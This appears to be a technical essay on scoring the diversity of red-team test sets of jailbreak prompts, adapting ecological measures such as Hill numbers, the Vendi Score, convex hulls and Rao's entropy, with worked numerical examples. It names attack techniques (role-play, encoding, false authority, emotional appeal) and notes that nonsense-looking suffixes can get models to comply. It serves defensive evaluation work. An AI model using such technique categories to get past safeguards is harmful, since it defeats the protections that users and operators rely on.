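The size of a Gini–Simpson index is hard to interpret. A set with k equally common, wholly different attack types scores 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for two types. Doubling the number of types from 100 to 200 only raises the score from 0.99 to 0.995.

An effective number avoids this problem. It is the number of equally common, wholly different types that would give the same diversity score. A set of k such types has Q = 1 − 1/k, so the effective number is 1/(1 − Q). The example set has three types, but its effective number is 2.63 if we ignore similarity (Q = 0.62) and 1.79 if we include it (Q = 0.44).

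The conversion requires dissimilarities between 0 and 1. Nunes, Alda and colleagues (2020), in *Representational Rényi Heterogeneity*, describe a version that rescales other distances so that the largest becomes 1. Rescaling can lower the effective number even when no two types have become more alike in the original distances. For example, three equally common types at equal distances from one another have an effective number of 3. If one of them moves ten times as far from the other two, the effective number drops to 1.88, because rescaling shrinks the distance between those two to 0.1. Nunes and colleagues still find the drop sensible, since the two types that stayed are now close together compared with the third.

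Hill numbers are a whole family of effective numbers, with an order q that sets how much weight common types get. They use only the shares. Nunes and colleagues derive them by asking how likely it is that q random draws all give the same type. The probability is the sum of pᵢ^q, and in a set with k equally common types it would be k^(1 − q). Setting the two equal and solving for k gives

D_q = (sum of pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q)).

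The formula also works for orders that aren't whole numbers. Order 0 counts the types, and order 2 gives the effective number for the Gini–Simpson index. The formula is undefined at order 1, but its limit there is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, exp(−sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ). At infinite order, the Hill number is 1 divided by the share of the most common type.

*Entropy and diversity* (Leinster, 2020) illustrates the choice of order with two bird communities, one with four species of which one dominates, and one with three equally common species. Two test sets could be compared in a similar way. The first has nine role-play attacks and one attack each using encoding, false authority and emotional appeal. The second is the Even set from earlier, which has four attacks in each of three categories.

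| Order q | Nine role-play attacks and three others | Even set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 2.31 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 3 |
| Infinite | 1.33 | 3 |

The set dominated by role-play is more diverse at order 0 and less diverse at orders 1 and above. Leinster doesn't think either judgement is wrong, since scientists choose different orders for different purposes. A low order is better for finding out whether a test set contains a rare attack, and a high order is better for finding out whether one technique accounts for most of the tests.

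The Leinster–Cobbold index adds similarity to the Hill numbers. For each type, we first calculate how similar it is, on average, to a random item from the set. In the example with 50% role-play, 30% emotional appeal and 20% encoding, take similarity as 1 minus dissimilarity. Role-play then has an average similarity of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.68, emotional appeal has 0.60 and encoding has 0.20. If aᵢ is the average similarity of type i, the index is

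L_q = (sum of pᵢ × aᵢ^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q)).

At order 2, the index is 1/(0.5 × 0.68 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.20) = 1.79, the same as the effective number from Rao's quadratic entropy. If no two types are at all similar, aᵢ equals pᵢ and the index becomes the Hill number.

The result can depend heavily on how the analyst turns distances into similarities. A common choice is e^(−ud), where d is the distance and u is a scaling factor. For the same three types, the index at order 2 is 1.43 if u is 1 and 2.37 if u is 5. At u = 0 all types count as identical and the index is 1, while very large values of u bring it close to the Hill number, 2.63. Nunes and colleagues say it is unclear how to validate the choice of u. They also found that another family of measures, the functional Hill numbers, can give an effective number higher than the number of types in the set.

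### The Vendi Score

Friedman and Dieng (2023) proposed the Vendi Score, an effective number that needs only a similarity for each pair of items, without types or shares. Calculating it for n prompts takes four steps.

1. Write the similarities in a table with n rows and n columns, with ones on the diagonal. The similarity function must be one that never produces negative eigenvalues, as is true of cosine similarity.
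2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, λ₁ to λₙ. They add up to 1, so we can treat them as if they were shares.
4. Calculate exp(−sum of λᵢ ln λᵢ), counting an eigenvalue of zero as zero.

The last step is the formula for the Hill number of order 1. In *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2024) prove a theorem that explains why eigenvalues can replace shares in this formula. If a collection consists of groups of exact copies, and the groups have nothing in common, the eigenvalues above zero are the shares of the groups. The Vendi Score then equals the Hill number, without anyone labelling the groups.

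For two prompts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s is 0.6, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2 and the Vendi Score is 1.65. For a prompt and a light paraphrase with a similarity of 0.99, the eigenvalues are 0.995 and 0.005 and the score is 1.03, so the paraphrase adds very little.

With embeddings, the eigenvalues show how the arrows are spread across perpendicular directions. P, Q, R and S lean mostly towards the diagonal halfway between the two axes, so that direction has an eigenvalue of 0.74 and the direction perpendicular to it has 0.26. The other two eigenvalues are zero because the toy embedding has only two dimensions. These eigenvalues give a Vendi Score of 1.77.

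The Vendi Score can also distinguish between sets that have the same average similarity. Suppose each prompt has a topic (malware or fraud) and a technique (role-play or encoding). Two prompts have a similarity of 1 if they share both, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither. One test set has two malware prompts that use role-play and two fraud prompts that use encoding. Another has one prompt for each of the four combinations. In both sets, a prompt's average similarity to the whole set is 0.5, so Rao's quadratic entropy is 0.5 and the Leinster–Cobbold index is 2. But the eigenvalues are 0.5 and 0.5 in the set with two combinations, and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 in the set with four, so the Vendi Scores are 2 and 2.83. Friedman and Dieng count this as an advantage over average dissimilarity, which doesn't reflect whether features such as topic and technique always occur together.

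Pasarkar and Dieng extended the score to every order q by putting the eigenvalues into the Hill formula. If attacks in the same category count as identical and attacks in different categories as wholly different, the Vendi scores of the two test sets equal the Hill numbers in the table above. In a demonstration with coloured shapes, one of the four classes was very rare, so the score of order 1 stayed near 3, while scores of orders below 1 came closer to 4. For image generators, Pasarkar and Dieng recommend an order between 0.1 and 0.5 to measure diversity, and infinite order to detect duplicates.

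A low order also gives more weight to trivial differences. The prompt and its light paraphrase score 1.03 at order 1 but 2 at order 0, because both eigenvalues are above zero. The eigenvalues alone can't show whether a small one comes from a rare attack or from a change of wording.

The Vendi score of order 2 can be calculated without eigenvalues, because it equals 1 divided by the average of the squared similarities. Su and colleagues list its logarithm as a separate measure, Rényi kernel entropy. For P to S the score is 1.63, while the Leinster–Cobbold index of order 2, which averages the similarities without squaring them, is 1.39. Squaring turns a similarity of 0.1 into 0.01, so the Vendi score gives much less weight to low similarities than the Leinster–Cobbold index does.

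### Nearest neighbours and spanning trees

Some measures use only a few of the distances. Mean nearest-neighbour distance, which many authors call Chamfer distance, averages the distance from each prompt to the one closest to it. P is closest to Q (0.20), Q and R are closest to each other (0.04), and S is closest to R (0.20), so the mean is 0.12.

A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the prompts, directly or through other prompts. It has n − 1 links for n prompts. For the four prompts, it links P to Q, Q to R and R to S, with a total length of 0.44. Su and colleagues use this total as the measure, whereas Cox and colleagues' formula gives the mean link length.

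These measures respond to local crowding, which the mean pairwise distance can miss. For example, four prompts at 0, 3, 6 and 9 on a line have a mean pairwise distance of 5, and so do two identical prompts at 0 with two more at 7.5.

| Measure | Prompts at 0, 3, 6, 9 | Prompts at 0, 0, 7.5, 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 5 | 5 |
| Mean nearest-neighbour distance | 3 | 0 |
| Total length of the minimum spanning tree | 9 | 7.5 |

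The mean pairwise distance stays the same because the larger distances between the two locations offset the two zeros. Zeros affect the mean even less in a big set. If a red team copies each of 5,000 different prompts once, each prompt has one duplicate among the 9,999 other prompts, and the mean pairwise distance falls by only 0.01%. The mean nearest-neighbour distance drops to zero because each prompt's nearest neighbour is its copy. The total length of the spanning tree doesn't change, because linking a prompt to its copy adds no length, but the mean length of a link falls by half.

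However, nearest-neighbour distance doesn't measure how far apart groups of prompts are. If the two prompts at 7.5 move to 100, the mean nearest-neighbour distance is still zero, while the length of the spanning tree grows from 7.5 to 100. The tree includes a link between the two groups, so its length depends on both the distances within each group and the gap between them.

Su and colleagues describe a measure, Energy, that also averages over all pairs but still makes close pairs matter. It treats prompts as electric charges that repel each other. In its simplest form it is minus the average of 1/d, so higher values (closer to zero) mean more diversity. For P to S, the six values of 1/d add up to 41, and 25 of this comes from Q and R. The score is −6.83, and an exact duplicate would make it minus infinity.

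### When pairwise similarities define a volume

Volume-based and dissimilarity-based measures aren't strictly separate. Leinster describes a single invariant, magnitude, from which many kinds of size can be derived, including the number of points in a set, volume and surface area. The magnitude of a finite set of prompts is the sum of all the entries in the inverse of its similarity matrix, where two prompts at distance d have similarity e^(−td).

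Two prompts at distance d have a magnitude of 2/(1 + e^(−td)), where t sets how finely magnitude distinguishes nearby prompts. At a distance of 1, the magnitude is 1.05 if t is 0.1 and almost exactly 2 if t is 10, so it behaves like an effective number of points. Magnitude also behaves like a length. For prompts on a line, with t = 1, it is 1 plus the sum of tanh(g/2) over the gaps g between neighbours.

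| Prompts on a line from 0 to 10 | Length of the convex hull | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 only | 10 | 2.00 |
| 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10 | 10 | 3.38 |
| Every whole number | 10 | 5.62 |
| Every tenth of a unit | 10 | 6.00 |

As the prompts fill the line, the magnitude approaches 6, which is 1 plus half the line's length. So a score computed only from pairwise distances ends up measuring the length of the region. Unlike the hull, it doesn't count the space between 0 and 10 as full when the only prompts are at the ends. Since the result depends on t, one version of the measure, MagArea, combines magnitudes over a range of t values.

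The log-determinant, which also turns pairwise similarities into a volume, uses the same eigenvalues as the Vendi Score, except that the Vendi Score divides them by n. For two prompts with a similarity of 0.6, the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4. Multiplying them gives the determinant, 0.64, and dividing each by 2 gives the shares behind the Vendi Score of 1.65. Friedman and Dieng consider the effective number easier to interpret than the volume. The effective number also handles duplicates better. If the red team includes both prompts twice, the determinant falls to zero, but the Vendi Score is still 1.65.

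## What happens when a set contains an extreme prompt or an empty middle?

Suppose a toy embedding places a red team's 100 prompts in a regular ten-by-ten grid that spans a unit square. Someone then adds a prompt at (3, 0.5), two units to the right of the square.

| Measure | 100 prompts | With the extreme prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull area | 1 | 2 | +100% |
| Mean nearest-neighbour distance | 0.11 | 0.13 | +17% |
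| Geometric mean of standard deviations | 0.32 | 0.36 | +12% |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.58 | 0.62 | +7% |
| Ball coverage of the square (radius 1/18) | 79% | 79% | none |

The hull's area doubles because the hull now includes a triangle between the right side of the square and the new prompt. The triangle has a base of 1 and a height of 2, so its area is 1. The new prompt, at the triangle's tip, is the only prompt in the triangle that lies outside the square.

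The mean pairwise distance rises much less because the new prompt takes part in only 100 of the 5,050 pairs. In general, if one prompt joins a set of n, then

new mean = (1 − 2/(n + 1)) × old mean + 2/(n + 1) × average distance from the new prompt to the others.

Here the new prompt is 2.52 from the others on average, and its weight in the mean is 2/101, or about 2%. A more extreme prompt can still raise the mean substantially. If the new prompt were at (101, 0.5), the mean would be 2.56, more than four times the original value, and the hull area would be 51. Cosine distance limits this effect because it can't exceed 2, so adding one prompt to a hundred can't raise the mean by more than 0.04.

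Ball coverage, the share of a stated reference space close to at least one prompt, doesn't change because the new prompt lies outside the square. If the reference space were a rectangle reaching to x = 3, adding the extreme prompt would raise coverage from 27.6% to 27.8%, because ball coverage would count the area around that prompt but not the space between it and the other prompts.

### An empty middle

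A set can also reach the edges of a space and leave the rest empty. Mironov and Prokhorenkova compare two ways of placing 16 points in a unit square. One puts four identical points at each corner, and the other spreads all 16 in an even four-by-four grid.

With the points at the corners, 24 of the 120 pairs have a distance of 0, 64 have a distance of 1 and 32 have a distance of 1.41, so the mean is 0.91. No other arrangement of 16 points in the square has a higher mean. The even grid has a mean of only 0.71, although most people would call it more diverse.

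| Measure | Four points at each corner | Even grid |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull area | 1 | 1 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Geometric mean of standard deviations | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Mean nearest-neighbour distance | 0 | 0.33 |
| Total length of the minimum spanning tree | 3 | 5 |
| Ball coverage (radius 1/6) | 9% | 79% |
| Radius of the largest empty circle centred in the square | 0.71 | 0.24 |

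Neither the hull area nor the mean correctly measures coverage of the middle. The hull area depends only on the outermost points, so it is the same whether the middle is full or empty. The mean is lower when the middle contains points. Suppose the red team rewrites one of the corner prompts so that it moves to the centre. It is now farther from the three prompts it used to coincide with, but closer to the other twelve. The mean falls from 0.91 to 0.885, the hull area stays at 1, and ball coverage doubles from 9% to 17%.

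This matters most when a program generates attacks and keeps the ones that raise the score. Mironov and Prokhorenkova point out that maximising average pairwise dissimilarity pushes all the points to the boundary and leaves the centre empty. Suppose one coordinate ran from plain requests to elaborate fiction, and the other from mild harms to severe ones. The set would contain only the four extreme combinations. It would lack half-disguised requests for moderately harmful help, which may well be what a typical misuser sends.

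Effective numbers can fail in the same way if they don't distinguish the prompts finely enough. With a similarity of e^(−ud), the Leinster–Cobbold index at u = 1 is 2.02 for the corners and 1.85 for the grid, so it still ranks the corners higher. At u = 5, the index is 3.94 for the corners and 8.21 for the grid. When u is small, the similarity is roughly 1 − ud, so the index ranks sets of equal size by their mean distance. When u is large, the index approaches the number of distinct locations, which is four for the corners and sixteen for the grid.

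*‘Holey’ niche! finding holes in niche hypervolumes using persistence homology* summarises a direct method ecologists use to look for holes: estimate a kernel-density hypervolume, compute the smallest convex hull that encloses it, and subtract the hypervolume from the hull. This leaves the parts of the hull where the density is low. According to the paper, the procedure rarely finds holes that don't exist. However, a hole among prompts may just be a place that no text would occupy.

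A tester can also report two numbers. *Functional volumes, niche packing and species richness*, a study of communities in the Congo Basin, uses hull volume to measure the amount of trait space and mean nearest-neighbour distance to measure how tightly the species pack into it. Together, these measures distinguish the two 16-point sets. But a tester should remove duplicates first, since copies would reduce the grid's nearest-neighbour distance to zero too.

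### Rare types

A prompt can be unusual because of where it lies or because there are few others like it. *Functional Rarity* (2017), a paper on ecological outliers, treats these as separate gradients, distinctiveness and scarcity, and defines 12 forms of rarity along them. Hill numbers depend only on scarcity, whereas hull volume depends only on distinctiveness, so a single prompt adds as much volume as a hundred in the same place.

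In a demonstration with coloured shapes, Pasarkar and Dieng included a fourth, very rare class, a black square. Lower orders of the Vendi Score detected it, but the order-1 score stayed near 3. Pasarkar and Dieng explain that the order-1 score in effect lumped the black square together with another rare class, a yellow diamond.

Suppose three wholly different techniques each make up a third of the attacks in a set. A red team then adds a fourth technique, and the shares become 33%, 33%, 33% and 1%.

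| Order q | Three techniques | With a fourth technique at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 3.79 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.32 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.06 |
| Infinite | 3 | 3.03 |

At order 1, each type adds −p ln p to the entropy, which is 0.37 for a technique with a 33% share but only 0.05 for the one with 1%. A tester who sees only the order-1 score of 3.14 could easily dismiss the extra 0.14 as rounding, when it is there because the set contains a fourth technique.

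The hull's volume, by contrast, depends on where the fourth technique's prompts lie. If they lie between the other three groups, as a mixture of role-play and encoding might, the hull doesn't grow at all. If they lie far outside, they can account for most of the volume. The effective numbers in the table are the same in both cases, because they are calculated as if the techniques were wholly different from each other.

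Low orders are sensitive to junk as well as to rare attacks. A single string of random characters counts as its own type, so it raises the order-0 score by 1.

### Is an extreme point noise or a real boundary?

Ecologists have argued about convex hulls since shortly after Cornwell and colleagues introduced them, though the early criticism wasn't mainly about outliers. Podani (2009), in *Convex hulls, habitat filtering, and functional diversity*, objected to inferring habitat filtering from a small hull, because competition can also make traits converge and disturbance can make some traits diverge. Likewise, a small hull around a red team's prompts doesn't show why the prompts are alike.

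Podani also warned that the volume can be zero or close to zero even when every trait has a wide range. Suppose 100 prompts lie along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) because longer prompts in the set are always more formal. Both coordinates cover their full range, but the hull has no area. Adding one long, informal prompt at (1, 0) raises the area to 0.5, half of the square, so a nearly flat hull is especially sensitive to an extreme point.

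Zero may still be a reasonable answer for the diagonal set, though. A rectangle drawn from the two ranges would have an area of 1 and would include long informal prompts and short formal ones, neither of which the set contains. In *Concepts and applications in functional diversity*, Mammola, Carmona and colleagues (2021) say that hulls have an advantage over rectangles because they leave out such missing corners. Zero reflects the missing combinations, but it is misleading if a reader takes it to mean that the prompts are all alike.

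Convex hulls are now routinely criticized for their sensitivity to outliers. Carmona's glossary definition of a convex hull mentions both this problem and the failure to detect gaps. Mammola and colleagues call hulls "extremely sensitive to outliers" and add that they perform poorly with small samples. A hull also treats the space between the extremes as uniformly filled, which Mammola and colleagues say can be either a limitation or a feature. In their scheme, a hull can only measure how much trait space a community occupies. Other measures are needed to show how different the species are and how regularly they are spaced.

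Some ecologists want this sensitivity to extremes. *The importance of rare species*, a study of 46 plant species in tall-grass prairies, used the hull to measure what rare species add to a community. A species contributed only if its traits went beyond those of the others. The main analysis ignored how abundant each species was, because a species that is rare now could become common when the environment changes. The same argument applies fairly well to attacks. A technique that only one tester has found may become common once somebody publishes it, and its present share of the test set is a poor guide to whether it will.

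*Projected losses of global mammal and bird ecological strategies* takes an intermediate approach. It fits its hypervolumes with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a smooth boundary around the data. The study describes this method as insensitive to outliers and recommends it when the extreme values are thought to mark the true limits of the data, as it assumes for mammals and birds. However, part of the method is random, so the volume can increase when species disappear. In a test set, deleting an attack could therefore improve the score.

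So the ecologists' choice of measure depends heavily on whether they trust the extreme points. They have more reason to trust them than a red team does, because a bird with an extraordinary beak is a real animal and belongs in the data unless somebody measured it wrongly. Anyone can make up a strange prompt, and a program rewarded for hull volume can generate any number of them.

In their work on synthetic personas, Paglieri and colleagues argue that outliers, such as rare users with extreme behaviour, often cause the critical failures in stress tests, and that matching the average user creates a false sense of robustness. But they also recognise that a generator could raise its diversity scores by writing incoherent or contradictory personas, so they examine realism separately. They report that the wider spread did not reduce realism. That is encouraging, but their questionnaire's five-point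 scale limits how extreme a nonsensical persona's scores can be, and a text embedding puts no such limit on a nonsensical prompt.

### Which remedies help?

The extreme prompt at (3, 0.5) could be gibberish, or it could be the only new attack in the set. A good remedy would remove it if it were gibberish and keep it if it were a new attack. An even better remedy would also reveal an empty middle.

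| Remedy | Extreme prompt is gibberish | Extreme prompt is a new attack | Empty middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimming | Removes it | Removes it | Stays hidden |
| Peeling | Removes it or reduces its effect | Does the same | Stays mostly hidden |
| Density threshold | Reduces it to a small patch or removes it | Does the same | Becomes visible |
| Validity check | Removes it | Keeps it, if the check is right | Stays hidden |

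Trimming means discarding a fixed share of the prompts, usually those furthest from the average. Discarding one of the 101 prompts removes the extreme one and returns the hull area to 1. Discarding five also removes the four prompts at the corners of the square, although nothing is wrong with them, and reduces the area to 0.98. Trimming also fails easily when the extreme prompt is duplicated. If the set contains three copies of the same gibberish, discarding one prompt leaves the area at 2.

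Peeling removes the prompts on the boundary of the hull, computes a new hull for the rest, and repeats this until none are left. A tester can report one of the inner hulls, which ignores the outermost layer, or the sum of the areas of all the hulls, which Mammola and colleagues list as a measure of the size of trait space. Adding the extreme prompt to the ten-by-ten grid raises this sum from 2.04 to 3.23. That is an increase of 59%, compared with 100% for a single hull, so the sum is less sensitive to the extreme prompt but still far more sensitive than the mean distance.

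The sum of the hull areas hardly helps with the empty middle, since it is 1 for the 16 points at the corners and 1.11 for the even grid. The result also depends on how the program removes duplicate points. If each round removes only one copy from each corner, the corners produce four hulls of area 1, and the sum of 4 makes them look much more diverse than the grid.

A hypervolume whose boundary is set by a density threshold can leave out the empty space between prompts. If each of the 101 prompts has a ball of radius 1/18, the balls don't overlap, and with a threshold low enough to count single balls, the extreme prompt adds 1% to the total area. If the balls are wider and only places where at least two overlap reach the threshold, the extreme prompt adds nothing. In both cases, the empty triangle and the hole between the four corners no longer count. Mammola and colleagues mention a related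 method, the α-shape, which produces a hull with pockets and voids by removing any part of the hull that a disc of a chosen radius can occupy without containing a point.

These three remedies use only a prompt's position, not its text. The gibberish and the new attack have the same position in the example, so no setting of the trimming share, the number of layers or the threshold can separate them. For safety testing, dropping the new attack is a worse mistake than keeping the gibberish, because it hides a technique that somebody might use, while keeping the gibberish inflates a score.

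In a validity check, a person or a language model reads the prompt and decides whether it is a real attempt to make the system fail. It is hard to define what counts as real. Readability is a poor criterion, since some automated attacks add strings that look like nonsense to a request and still get a model to comply. Success is also a poor criterion, because a robust system may resist a serious attack. A better approach is to check whether the prompt has a harmful goal and an identifiable means of reaching it, and to try doubtful strings on several systems before discarding them. This takes much less work if the tester checks only the prompts that have a large effect on the score.

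To find those prompts, a tester can remove each one in turn and recompute the score. Mammola and colleagues call the difference in volume an observation's contribution. They also describe its originality, which is its average distance to all the others, and its uniqueness, which is its distance to the closest one. The extreme prompt contributes 1 of the hull's total area of 2, and has an originality of 2.52 and a uniqueness of 2.00. A prompt at one of the left-hand corners of the square contributes 0.006. The tester has to remove duplicates before this calculation too. In the set with four points at each corner, every prompt contributes nothing, because removing it leaves its copies at the same corner and the hull doesn't change.

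If the extreme prompt is a real attack, the red team can write variants of it with different goals and wordings. A cluster of these variants would pass a density threshold that a single prompt fails, and it would test the technique more thoroughly. The hull area would barely change, because the first prompt had already extended the hull to that region.

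## How do the measures respond to variation within a category?

Before computing a diversity score, a tester has to decide whether each point represents a category or a single prompt. If a test set has four categories with 25 prompts each, the tester can average the embeddings in each category and score the four averages, or score all 100 prompts. Averaging removes the variation within each category, because 25 distinct attacks can have the same average as 25 copies of a single attack. Scoring all 100 prompts includes that variation, but a high score could then mean that the categories are far apart or that the prompts within them vary a lot.

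Ecologists face the same choice between species and individual organisms. *Traits Without Borders* (Carmona, de Bello and colleagues, 2016) reports that ecologists have traditionally represented each species by its average trait values, assuming that species differ from one another much more than individuals within a species do. *Integrating intraspecific trait variability in functional diversity* (Palacio, Ottaviani and colleagues, 2025) describes species as mosaics of individuals and reports growing interest in including the differences within a species, called intraspecific trait variability.

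### What changed when ecologists measured individuals

In *Assessing the Importance of Intraspecific Variability in Dung Beetle Functional Traits*, Griffiths, Louzada and colleagues (2016) measured 1,962 beetles from three forest sites in the Brazilian Amazon. In the 13 most common species, differences within species accounted for only 5% of the variance in body mass and 3% of the variance in back leg length. But using individual beetles instead of species averages widened the range of body mass by 87% and the range of leg length by 22%. A range is convex hull volume in one dimension, so it depends only on the two most extreme points. A few unusually heavy beetles can therefore widen it a lot while adding little to the variance.

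The wider range didn't greatly change how the communities compared. Griffiths and colleagues calculated each community's range both ways and used a regression to check how well the two versions agreed. Using species averages lost 16% of the information about the range of body mass and 4% for leg length. They concluded that averages are good enough for beetles from a fairly small area, though they expect individual differences could matter more over larger distances.

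*Including intraspecific trait variability to avoid distortion of functional diversity* (2021) compared six methods on 40 plant and 61 ant communities. Using species averages distorted the results for both convex hulls and Rao's quadratic entropy, the expected dissimilarity of two random draws. It made some environmental factors appear to affect diversity when they didn't, and hid some real effects. Among the methods that included individuals, the volume-based index was highly sensitive to individuals with extreme traits, while Rao's entropy gave consistent results whichever scales of variation the method included.

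For a test set, this suggests scoring individual prompts, whichever type of measure the tester uses. In *Including intraspecific variability in functional diversity*, Cianciaruso, Batalha and colleagues extend an existing species-level measure to individuals. Carmona and colleagues go further and replace each species' single point with a trait probability density, a curve that shows how likely each trait value is. They build it in four steps, which have close equivalents for prompts.

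1. Place a kernel, or small mound of density, on each individual (a prompt).
2. Combine the kernels of each species (a category) into one curve with a total area of 1.
3. Add the species' curves, weighted by their shares, to get the curve for a community (a test set).
4. Combine the communities' curves to get the curve for a region (a pool of several test sets).

The dissimilarity of two curves is 1 minus the area they share. It can reveal differences that averages miss. Suppose that, on a single axis, category X is spread evenly from 4 to 6 and category Y is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Both have an average of 5, so the distance between the averages is zero. But the curves share an area of only 0.2, so their dissimilarity is 0.8.

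Carmona and colleagues also split dissimilarity into two parts. The first arises when each curve reaches places the other doesn't, and the second when the curves have different heights in the same places. X lies entirely inside Y, so under their method all of the 0.8 comes from different heights. A tester could apply the same calculation to two red teams' test sets to find out whether the teams explored different regions or put different amounts of effort into the same one.

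### Splitting Rao's quadratic entropy

*Quantifying the relevance of intraspecific trait variability for functional diversity* proposes a way to split the variance in a community's traits into within-species and between-species parts. Rao's quadratic entropy (Q) splits in exactly the same way if dissimilarity is squared straight-line distance, because Q is then twice the total variance, as Eguchi shows.

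Let w_c be category c's share of the prompts, m_c the average position of its prompts, and m the average position of all prompts in the set. For a prompt x in category c,

x − m = (x − m_c) + (m_c − m).

Squaring both sides gives

|x − m|² = |x − m_c|² + |m_c − m|² + 2(x − m_c)·(m_c − m).

Now average over the prompts in the category. The differences x − m_c average to zero, so the last term disappears. Weighting each category by its share, adding the results and doubling them gives

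Q = (sum of w_c × Q_c) + (sum of 2 × w_c × |m_c − m|²),

where Q_c is Rao's entropy for category c alone. The left-hand sum is the within-category part. The right-hand sum, the between-category part, is the score that the tester would get by using one point per category. So the score for individual prompts equals the score for category averages plus the weighted average of the scores within categories.

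The split also works for cosine distance between embeddings of length 1, which is half the squared straight-line distance. Rao's entropy is 0.28 for the four prompts P (1, 0), Q (0.8, 0.6), R (0.6, 0.8) and S (0, 1). If P and Q form one category and R and S form another, each category has an entropy of 0.10 and the between-category part is 0.18.

With straight-line distance, the within-category and between-category parts don't generally add up to the total. For example, one category could contain half the prompts, all at 0, while the other has equal numbers at −1 and 1. Both categories average 0, so the between-category part, which is based on the distance between averages, is 0. The within-category part is 0.5, but Rao's entropy for the whole set is 0.75. The remaining 0.25 arises because prompts from different categories can be far apart even when the category averages coincide.

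### Alpha, beta and gamma diversity

Ecologists use alpha diversity for the average diversity within subgroups, beta diversity for the differences between subgroups, and gamma diversity for the diversity of all subgroups pooled together. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) explains the terms with two forests that have the same 50 species. In the first forest, every plot contains all 50 species, while in the second, each plot contains a single species that varies from plot to plot. Both forests have the same gamma diversity, but the first has high alpha and low beta diversity, and the second has low alpha and high beta diversity.

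When four red teams pool their prompts, the pool can also have the same gamma diversity whether each team covers all four categories or each covers a different one. But if one team's prompts turn out to be unusable, the specialised teams' pool loses a whole category, while the other pool still has all four. If the teams are individually varied but all explore the same region, adding another similar team does little to make the pool more diverse.

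Schaeffer and colleagues used these measures to re-examine a claim that language models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts. For each of 12 topics, they asked 15 models for a metaphor and collected 50 answers from each model. With cosine distance, Rao's entropy averaged 0.191 within models and 0.341 for the pooled answers. The difference of 0.150 is the diversity between models, so about 56% of the pooled diversity was present within a typical model.

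Published alpha and beta figures may not add up to the pooled score, depending on how beta was calculated. For their plots, Schaeffer and colleagues rescaled each model's average embedding to length 1, which gives a beta of 0.184 and brings the sum of alpha and beta to 0.375, more than the pooled score. They point out that the rescaled figure measures only whether the averages point in similar directions, and that the exact split requires the averages before rescaling.

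Most other scores don't split into within-model and between-model parts that add up to the total. One example is effective rank, which estimates how many directions the answers vary in by applying the Vendi Score's formula to the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix. It averaged 17.4 within models and 6.5 between the models' averages, but 43.7 for the pooled answers. Schaeffer and colleagues say this is consistent with the pool varying in directions that no single model uses.

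Variation within a category can also be small by one measure and large by another. Of the 12 topics, "time" had the lowest Rao's entropy within models, at 0.144, but the second-highest effective rank. Most of the answers compared time to a river and differed only slightly, but in many directions. A category of lightly reworded prompts could show the same pattern.

A higher Rao's entropy doesn't necessarily mean more ideas either. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling imagery without clichés, the pooled entropy rose from 0.341 to 0.443. A language model labelled a sample of the answers by idea, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. This result isn't conclusive, because the share of answers that the model couldn't place under any common idea became much larger, and some of those answers may have contained new ideas.

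### Variation at the edge and in the middle

A category's position can affect the size of a convex hull more than the variation within the category does. Suppose four equally large categories lie at the corners of a unit square, and each consists of identical prompts. The variance is 0.25 on each axis, so Rao's entropy with squared distance, which is twice the total variance, is 2 × 0.5 = 1.00. The hull area is also 1.00.

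Now suppose the prompts in each category fill a small square evenly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each axis. This adds 0.01 to the variance on each axis, so Rao's entropy rises by 2 × 0.02 to 1.04. Each small square has sides of 0.1 × √12, or about 0.35, and extends half that length past the original square's sides. As the number of prompts increases, the hull's sides therefore approach 1.35 and its area approaches about 1.81.

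Prompts occupy less than half of the area the hull gains. The parts of the small squares outside the unit square cover 0.36, and the other 0.45 is empty strips between the categories.

Adding a fifth category of the same size at the centre shows the effect of position.

| Which of the five categories varies | Rao's entropy (squared distance) | Limiting hull area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.800 | 1.00 |
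| Only the central category | 0.808 | 1.00 |
| Only one corner category | 0.808 | 1.23 |

The same variation adds 0.008 to Rao's entropy wherever the category lies. The hull grows by 23% if the category is at a corner, and not at all if it is in the centre.

### Paraphrase padding

Paraphrase padding means adding many reworded copies of attacks that a test set already contains. In the simplest case, the copies have exactly the same embedding as the original. The example in the table starts with one prompt at each corner of a unit square and adds 12 copies, either all at one corner or three at each.

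| Measure | Four prompts | 12 copies at one corner | Three copies at each corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 1.14 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Rao's entropy (squared distance) | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Hill number of order 2 (each corner is a category) | 4 | 1.49 | 4 |
| Mean nearest-neighbour distance | 1 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Total length of the minimum spanning tree | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Convex hull area | 1 | 1 | 1 |

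When all the copies are at one corner, 78 of the 120 pairs have a distance of zero, so the mean distance falls from 1.14 to 0.40. The set still contains all four original attacks, so it can expose every weakness it could before. The drop therefore breaks the rule that adding a test should not lower coverage. However, the lower mean correctly reflects that most of the set now repeats one attack, which matters if the tester also reports an average success rate.

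Rao's entropy and the Hill number depend on the shares of the four attacks, so including three copies of each attack doesn't change them. The mean pairwise distance falls to 0.91 because its formula leaves out each prompt's distance to itself but includes the zero distances between copies.

Real paraphrases usually lie near the original prompt instead of exactly on it. If the 12 paraphrases scatter around their corner, some will probably fall outside the square and increase the hull's area, by up to 23% if they stay within a small square like the ones above. Padding can therefore lower the mean distance and raise the hull volume at the same time, so a red team could report the same change as a loss or a gain in diversity.

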